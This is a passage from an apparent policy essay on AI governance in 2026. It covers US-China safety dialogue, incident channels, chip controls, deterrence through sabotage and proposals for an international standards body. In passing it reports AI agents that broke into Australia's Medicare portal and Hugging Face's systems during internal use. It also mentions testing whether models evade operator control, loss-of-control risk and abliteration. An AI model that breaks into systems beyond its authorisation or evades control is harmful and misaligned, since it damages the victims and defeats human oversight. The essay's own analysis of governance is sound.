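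The case for relying on existing law is much stronger if the danger is small. At the UN, Trump said that the people who now predict that AI will kill everyone once said global warming would do so within 12 years. The comparison is poor because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, and the 12-year figure comes from a 2018 UN report that contained no prediction of human extinction. The report covered how quickly emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 1.5 degrees.

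Sceptics have better arguments. The break-ins of 2026 did little lasting damage, and delay would also harm people if AI speeds up medical research. Huang has argued that frightening stories discourage investment that would make AI safer. He profits from rapid growth, but Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI have commercial interests too, although the slowdown they support would also hold back their own companies. Motives therefore do not settle the question. However, safety researchers had long warned about break-ins of this kind, which counts against the sceptics, and a mild first case is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do. Trump himself told the General Assembly that "we have to be careful".

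### Supply chains, chips and a company accord

The United States offers agreements with selected partners instead of a global regime. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to join. Its members aim to secure everything that AI hardware depends on, from minerals to finished chips, with each contributing what it does best. Helberg wrote that one country might supply computing power and others minerals, talent or capital. *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, a brief EconoTimes item relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that in November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China.

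These pacts determine who gets the technology, and they could make a group of friendly countries less vulnerable to Chinese pressure. According to the available accounts, they do not limit what a developer may build or release. But a coalition that includes South Korea's memory-chip makers could one day attach safety conditions to its exports.

Some outsiders see the coalition as pressure to choose a side. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against a "petty us-vs.-them clique", though China has an obvious interest in saying so. Emrys Schoemaker's *The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026) is less partisan and argues that the rival models led by the United States, China and the UN all narrow the choices of states with little capacity of their own. Landau counted more than 20 countries behind the AI Opportunity initiative. About as many leaders called for binding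 safety measures in September 2026, and a government could consistently support both.

Export controls on chips are the administration's most direct way to stay ahead, because they slow a rival without its consent. American policy on them has shifted. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups and capped the number of advanced chips most of them could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before it took effect. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip than any it could then legally sell to China, to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Curi reports that in September 2026 officials were still debating what should replace the diffusion rule.

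Supporters of selling advanced American chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny Huawei customers. But Huawei makes far too few chips to quickly replace any that the United States withheld. If AI is a race with no second place, selling a rival better chips is hard to justify. Even strictly enforced export controls have limits. Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier with far less compute, and a chip ban does not make American developers more careful.

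The administration relies on the companies for that. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Huang, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four steps for companies, including "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time".

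Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other because their businesses were at stake if something went wrong. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that day that the accord's scope and enforcement were unclear. It is not legally enforceable (*Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, Hürriyet Daily News).

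The accord could ease domestic competitive pressure, since no company loses ground by submitting to audits if its American rivals do the same. But according to press reports of the terms, an auditor who finds a serious fault can report it only to the company's own board. A company that decides the fault does not justify a delay faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. The administration also distrusts rules written by incumbents, yet Zuckerberg says the company leaders drafted these principles themselves.

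### Deterrence in place of agreement

A government that rejects treaties could still try to restrain its rivals by threatening them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

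Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from what a state would do if it saw a rival close to building superintelligence. The rival might dominate everyone else if it succeeded, and everyone might suffer if it lost control of the system. Since both outcomes are intolerable, the threatened state would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to attacks on power supplies, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. A government that expects this response has little to gain from racing for dominance, so it holds back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly describes the position of the great powers. To make it more stable, they would have states spell out the steps of escalation and build large data centres away from cities. They would also have states keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and invest in their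 own AI industries.

MAIM needs no treaty, so it avoids the risk that a rival would break one. Its critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to detect than a nuclear launch because it is gradual and happens partly in researchers' heads, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that watches only chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in method, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and attack it. Sabotage might also delay a project by only weeks, because developers can copy a model's parameters to other sites and resume training there.

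MAIM could also lead to war. It would have a state strike first, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power, at a project that has harmed nobody yet, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the nuclear analogy in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge of what a rival is doing.

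That is true, but better knowledge would make a mistaken attack less likely, and the obvious ways to get it are agreed thresholds, regular contact and some form of inspection. A stable version of MAIM would therefore need much of what a treaty needs. MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the administration's hopes of victory, because the United States cannot simply win the race if China can credibly threaten to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence.

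### Divisions in Washington

The administration's position on AI regulation is not consistent. Curi describes a struggle for influence between the Commerce Department, which holds most of the regulatory powers, and the White House science office that Kratsios leads. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". While American officials at the G20 meeting pressed other countries not to set up new AI regulators, their colleagues at home were considering one. It would resemble FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. The White House had also completed a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release, but had not published it.

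In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the stance of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. Yet Trump agreed with Xi that same week to set up a channel for AI incidents. He seemed reluctant afterwards, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

Trump had sounded keener a year earlier. In his September 2025 speech to the General Assembly, he said that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The convention has no routine inspections, so this was a more ambitious offer than anything he has proposed for AI itself. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI.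 The two statements are compatible if the United States objects to a general authority over AI but accepts international checks on a single, clearly defined danger.

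## The case for separate national safeguards and limited US–China contact

The United States and China can work on AI safety separately and still keep in touch. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls this "AI safety in parallel". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), he argued that the two governments probably cannot conclude binding agreements with real force at present. But each can still make its own systems safer, and has reasons to do so whatever the other does. This requires less of Washington than a treaty would, and it is close to what the Trump administration has agreed with China so far.

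### Sharing methods without bargaining

Sheehan notes that even the leading researchers do not know how to keep AI systems safe as they become more capable. He therefore cares less about whether the United States and China follow the same rules than about whether both get better at building safe systems.

Contact between the United States and China would be meant to spread safety methods, such as tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control, and to let each government see what precautions the other takes. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and people outside government could cover the rest in unofficial meetings, known as Track II dialogues.

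Some safety methods also help people build dangerous systems. A detailed test of whether a model can design a pathogen, for instance, shows a developer which skills the model still lacks. Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that add far more safety than capability. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, officials can discuss their general approach to testing instead.

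The two-state example shows how a state can gain by helping its rival. Suppose both states are fast, so that the risk of disaster is 25 per cent and each has an even chance of leading. One gives the other a safety test that lowers the risk to 20 per cent but reduces the giver's chance of leading to 48 per cent. If each state would lose 100 points in a disaster, the giver's expected result rises from 12.5 points to 18.4. If sharing the test instead reduced the giver's chance of leading to 40 per cent, its expected result would fall to 12, and it would do better to keep the test to itself. Nobody can measure safety and capability this precisely, so officials would have to argue about many cases between these extremes.

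Seeing the other side's precautions matters because a government that knows nothing about them will assume the worst. Sheehan does not ask either side to trust the other's promises. American officials cannot take their Chinese counterparts' word that they are testing for a danger, but talking with them often shows whether they have thought seriously about the problem. Even this weak evidence can be enough in an assurance problem, where neither state needs to be certain that the other is being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, more conversation will not remove the incentive to move fast.

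Sheehan would reject a deal in which China offers more safety work in exchange for looser American controls on chips, and he would walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. He argues that safety is a complex, changing problem, and that a government that works on it only as a concession to a foreign power will do it badly. This argument is weaker for measures that outsiders can check. A country could dislike a limit on training runs and still keep to it if it got chips in return and expected inspectors to notice a breach.

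### What China's own rules cover

Safety in parallel requires each country to have its own safeguards. Sheehan calls China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. Since 2022, Chinese regulators have required companies to register many of the algorithms that recommend content. Interim measures that took effect in August 2023 also require companies to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion.

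Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards behind these rules. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee told developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also set pass marks, such as requiring a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse.

The early rules mainly protected the state's control of information online. The first category of forbidden content in the 2024 document is material that violates "core socialist values". According to Sheehan, regulators have since used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content, impose strict rules on companion chatbots and begin work on safeguards for AI agents. He thinks American officials could learn from the registration and testing systems without copying the censorship.

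The 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and this gap matters to other countries. OpenAI was running its agent internally when the agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, so a rule with this exemption would not have covered a similar case at a Chinese company.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to such talks. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording published by the White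 House did not provide for verification, but it addressed a specific danger in precise terms.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 reopened the subject. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with helping to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, were less sure what the new channels would deliver. Sheehan says the two countries agreed on a government dialogue after the summit, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the leaders discussed the idea in May without formalising it.

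The first exchange took place in New York on September 20th, when Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier in charge of economic policy. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and might meet again in two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry also counted the meeting as the first AI dialogue, but treated it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Sheehan wants safety kept separate from bargaining, which is harder when the same officials are also negotiating over tariffs.

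Trump and Xi confirmed the plan during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used almost the same wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), but wrote "AI" throughout and promised the exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text contains no such agreement.

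These few sentences are the core of what both governments have put in writing, but Bessent has gone further in spoken remarks. On 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and the leaders' next meeting to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

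That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the Chinese written account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump listed super intelligence among the areas for more cooperation. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026), a brief news item, does not describe the guardrails.

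The next day Bessent gave a more specific account, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xiong's account contains nothing on military decisions. The scope of the agreement is also unclear, because Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles might violate the first version but comply with the second.

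It is unclear whether the dialogue itself has met since September. On 8 October China's foreign ministry declined to say when it would meet and referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Neither Xiong's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a session between officials. Either government could treat the leaders' conversation as the exchange the two had promised for November.

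### How an incident channel would work

In mid-November the governments had still not announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Berkowitz had also found it unclear which incidents would count. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

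Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese electricity company's computers during a test that has gone wrong. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers and cannot tell whether it is an accident or sabotage. A useful notice would reach Beijing within hours. American officials would explain when the activity began, which systems the agent had reached and what the company was doing to stop it. They would also state that their government had not ordered the intrusion and name an engineer the Chinese side could call. They would not need to reveal how the model works.

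The threshold for such a notice is difficult to set. Officials might overlook serious incidents if they were notified of every unauthorised action by an agent, but a warning reserved for catastrophes would come too late. One workable rule would be to send a notice when a system is active in the other country's networks and its operator cannot stop it, or when the victim could easily mistake the incident for a state attack.

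Governments would send the notices, but companies usually learn of an incident first. OpenAI took 83 days to inform Australia of the Medicare breach. A line between governments would not have shortened that delay unless OpenAI had also been required to tell the American government quickly. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan.

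A state might also choose not to report an accident, because doing so means admitting a failure and may expose a secret project or a weakness that others could exploit. The recipient may not believe the report, since a saboteur would also claim to have had an accident. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, which China denied. Officials in Beijing may hesitate to report an accident at one of those firms if they expect Washington to use it to support another accusation.

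States therefore have the most reason to give notice when the victim would find out anyway, and the least when a dangerous failure stays inside a laboratory, even though other developers might learn a great deal from it.

### Hotlines and rules at sea

The Moscow–Washington hotline is the obvious precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly by teleprinter. They preferred written messages to telephone calls because text gives translators and leaders time to think.

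Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders would not misread the flights. The hotline agreement did not require either leader to send a warning, and it did not limit any weapons. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, helping each government avoid misreading the other's actions.

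The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further by changing how the two navies behaved. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at close range. The agreement required commanders to keep clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals and stop aiming weapons at them in simulated attacks. The navies also gave notice of dangerous exercises and met every year to review incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

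This precedent applies only partly to AI. Sailors on both sides could see a near-collision, and each navy commanded its own ships. With AI, private companies hold much of the evidence, and their governments may not know what the companies are testing. The yearly review is easier to copy. Specialists could compare incidents in private, including those too minor to justify an urgent call.

American and Chinese leaders have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence ministries have had one since 2008, but communication has been poor in emergencies. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American diplomats spent hours trying to get through. China cancelled several military channels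 in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Contact has gone better before an incident than after one. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming. In 1999 and 2023, Chinese officials would not or could not answer, and a new telephone line would not fix that problem. Chinese officers have also objected that crisis lines can encourage American forces to take more risks near China. In the September text, China's foreign ministry recorded a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

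### Talk without obligations

The September texts don't require either government to test a model, delay a release or regulate a company. Leaders could still point to the dialogue when voters or allies ask what they are doing about AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, took the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as a sign that the two sides want more durable stability. A fair test of that reading is whether officials meet regularly, exchange methods that developers then use, and report an incident they could have hidden.

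Parallel measures also do not remove the pressure to race. Harjani expects little change in competition, because companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage. Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A government may fix a fault that threatens its own networks out of self-interest, but it is much less likely to delay a valuable model for months for the same reason while its rival continues. Better safety tests could even speed up the race if they made developers confident enough to release models sooner.

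Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus rather than the immediate goal, and thinks it would be a mistake to start with very ambitious aims. He concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case the two countries would have to adapt quickly. But he names no event or level of capability that would show it had failed. Treaties take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for clear proof of failure before starting work on something stronger may run out of time.

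The Cold War gives some support to starting small, because modest agreements did not prevent larger ones. Less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, the United States and the Soviet Union joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The two superpowers signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before their first limits on nuclear missiles. In both cases, however, they were already negotiating the larger agreement when they signed the smaller one, whereas the United States and China have not announced any negotiations on binding limits for AI.

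## The case for an international body that sets and checks standards

In June 2026, an American company's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia. In most countries, as in Australia, citizens and businesses use frontier models that a few American and Chinese developers build and test, and the government hears about failures if the developer decides to tell it. Many of these governments therefore want a permanent international institution for frontier AI, with staff who work between summits.

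The body's staff would maintain common tests, so that a model's score for helping with biological weapons, for example, would mean the same in every country. They would collect reports of serious incidents and pass on warnings. They would also examine models directly instead of relying on developers' descriptions. A shared body would also reduce duplicated work. If thirty governments each tested the same ten new models a year, they would carry out 300 evaluations, many by teams without the necessary skills. The body could test each model and repeat the test as a check with only 20 evaluations.

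### Panels, standards, inspectors and laboratories

People who call for "an international body" can have different organisations in mind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, describes four, grouped by function. A scientific panel would establish what experts agree on about AI's abilities and risks. A governance organisation would write safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. One joint laboratory would develop advanced AI and share access to it, and another would give safety researchers the computing power and models they need.

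Ho and colleagues put standards and monitoring in one organisation, but the two tasks require very different powers. Engineers can write a standard from published research, whereas inspectors need to be given access. As for the laboratories, sharing advanced AI widely could also spread its dangerous uses, and a separate safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies that have the frontier models.

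Recent plans for joint laboratories come largely from fear of dependence on foreign AI. According to AMC Insights (2026), a memo series from Uppsala University, a mid-sized state can adopt foreign frontier systems and risk losing access to them, or hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. The memo proposes a third option, in which such states pool compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar plan, in which the partners would compete on reliability rather than try to match their rivals' scale everywhere. A joint laboratory might reduce its members' dependence on Washington and Beijing. But it would add another developer to the race, and its members would gain no say over how OpenAI or Z.ai tests a model.

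Governments have already created panels, forums and a network for comparing tests. They have not created a worldwide inspectorate.

| Body or process | What it does | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Leaders issue declarations and companies make promises | None in law; 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul |
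| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Government institutes compare methods and run joint tests | None of its own; members rely on national law or a company's consent |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts assess the evidence each year | None; its reports may not prescribe policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies and civil society meet to exchange views | None |
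| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds only states that ratify it; exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use |

The scientific work has gone furthest. Bengio, a computer scientist who helped found modern AI, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review that began after the Bletchley summit. The 2026 edition drew on 100 experts and ran to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report was presented shortly before the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The United States opposed even this modest body, voting with Paraguay against the appointment of its members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February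 2026.

The United States belongs to the network of institutes, and under President Biden it signed the Council of Europe convention but did not ratify it. The convention's exemption for research excludes most of what happens to a frontier model before release.

### The Call for Control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Its main content is three requests to companies, governments and UN members.

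Under the Call, companies are to develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company can test its own models, but only a law or a binding contract can make testing mandatory for its competitors, and the Call does not say who should write one. If "deployment" means public release, the testing requirement would also have applied too late for the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, which happened during internal use and testing.

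Governments and regional organisations are asked to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". None of this requires a new institution, and the existing network could do much of it with more money and members.

The new body appears only in the request to UN members, which asks them to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". A state could satisfy that wording just by discussing the idea. Stubb was firmer in Finnish, urging UN members in the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) to act so that such bodies exist. The institution would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems cross agreed levels of capability. Enabling verification could mean sending inspectors or developing methods for governments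 to use themselves.

The power to convene states is the most original part of the Call. Suppose the agreed threshold were the ability to shut down a national electricity grid without human help. If evaluators found a model that could do this, governments would have to meet, which might save weeks of argument over whether the matter was urgent. But they would not have to do anything at the meeting, and the developer could continue in the meantime. The Call defines no thresholds and sets no deadline.

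At the launch, 22 leaders had signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries were European, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. The others included Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day another country had joined, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories include many buyers of frontier AI, but not the United States or China, which build nearly all of it.

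Some campaigners wanted limits that the Call does not contain. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with extreme risks, responded by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI (Brakel, *We must pressure AI companies*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chain to agree on "red lines", uses of AI that nobody may permit (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

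### Paris, Bridgetown and the G20

France, which had not signed the Call at its launch, gathered about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads in Paris and online in November. President Emmanuel Macron's priorities were public and independent assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts, and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call of 9 November, which both governments and companies signed.

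The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Both also list Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

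The Paris Call is more specific than the September text about what developers should do. They commit to disclosing known risks and to having ways to shut down the models they control, "including during training and internal use", which would cover the kind of model that caused the 2026 break-ins. They also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers and agree that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. The signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and build a public repository.

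The Paris Call is weaker, however, on institutions. Its safety standards are those that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories agree to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reports would help. The Dutch version, unlike the Canadian one, lists verification as an urgent priority, but neither gives anybody the task of verifying. Governments can sign without accepting an outside authority, which may help explain why Britain, France and Japan joined.

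Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He was speaking in Bridgetown, Barbados, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Governments could agree on a declaration in that time, but they are unlikely to agree on a treaty. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do most of the persuading.

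Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to broker a global AI agreement there. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards, according to ABC News. The G20's great advantage is that its members include the United States, China, India, Japan and the European Union. But it has no permanent staff, its members decide by consensus, and its communiqués do not bind them, so it could more easily endorse a standards body than act as one. American officials also argued against new AI regulators at the G20 meeting of September 2026.

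In the meantime, Britain is making smaller arrangements. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart will share testing practices, and the two governments will look for ways to make international AI rules more compatible. The statement expressly creates no legal rights or obligations.

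### What company heads asked of the Security Council

The leaders of three AI companies supported common standards at the Security Council on 23 September, two days after the launch of the Call for Control. The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under Britain's presidency (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025), but the September meeting was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026).

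Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to exchange warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states check each other's commitments, and for global tests of the risks of misuse and loss of control.

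Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, wanted more openness and suggested making companies share complete logs of what their agents did. Hugging Face's own timeline of the break-in contains about 17,600 actions over five days. Delangue was also the most critical of frightening stories about AI, and argued that concentrating powerful systems in a few companies and countries was the greater danger.

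Bengio asked for an agreed definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. He also called for licences for frontier AI, which would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to get permission before going ahead. He rejected the argument that competition leaves companies no choice, telling the ambassadors that companies have said "they would slow down if they could" and that they can.

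Amodei had already published a three-part plan in an essay on 12 September: permanent independent evaluators inside the major companies, shared standards across the industry, and international cooperation on AI risks (Helsinki Times, *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO*, 2026). The order makes sense because evaluators could start work before governments reach any agreement.

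OpenAI's leaders have been asking for a global authority for longer. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most advanced projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Altman again said that the world might need such a body and that it should be able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. Xinhua's account of his September requests does not mention an inspectorate.

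Common rules would keep a cautious company from losing ground to its rivals, but they would also suit a company that wanted to replace stricter national laws with a lenient international standard. Asking for regulation does not commit a company to any particular rule, and the details of the rules it supports will show which motive is stronger. Evaluators who can see a model in training and delay its release would inconvenience any developer, unlike a shared list of definitions.

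At the same meeting, Russia was little more encouraging than Kratsios had been for the United States. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the Russian representative said that human control over AI came first, but that each state should decide on its own controls. He wanted dialogue to stay between governments and work by consensus, which would give Russia a veto over any standard.

### China and the United Nations

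China supports an international organisation in principle, more openly than the United States does. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan in July 2025, both of which give the UN a central role. When Premier Li Qiang presented the plan in Shanghai, he proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered the city as its headquarters. The plan covers testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response, but it devotes at least as much space to spreading AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries.

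Chinese interests explain much of this. Developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them already buy Chinese telecommunications equipment. Hosting the organisation in Shanghai would give the Chinese government influence over its staff and agenda. Li combined his proposal with complaints about chip shortages and restrictions on exchange, and an organisation devoted to sharing technology would be a convenient place to attack American export controls. At the Security Council in September 2026, Fu Cong, China's ambassador, urged countries to promote open-source models, which are the Chinese industry's speciality.

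Self-interest does not make the proposals worthless. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Zhipu, now Z.ai, was among the 16 companies that made safety commitments at Seoul. China also has real domestic testing rules. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one American and one Chinese resolution on AI without a vote, and each country co-sponsored the other's. Neither resolution required anyone to open a laboratory to inspectors, which helps explain why they passed so easily.

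Fu also told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. That principle is hard to combine with independent testing before release, since serious testing must sometimes keep a model off the market. Beijing's response to a concrete request would reveal more about its intentions than any speech. One such request would be to let foreign evaluators examine the next Kimi or GLM model a month before release. Washington has not agreed to the equivalent for American models either.

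### Who would open the door

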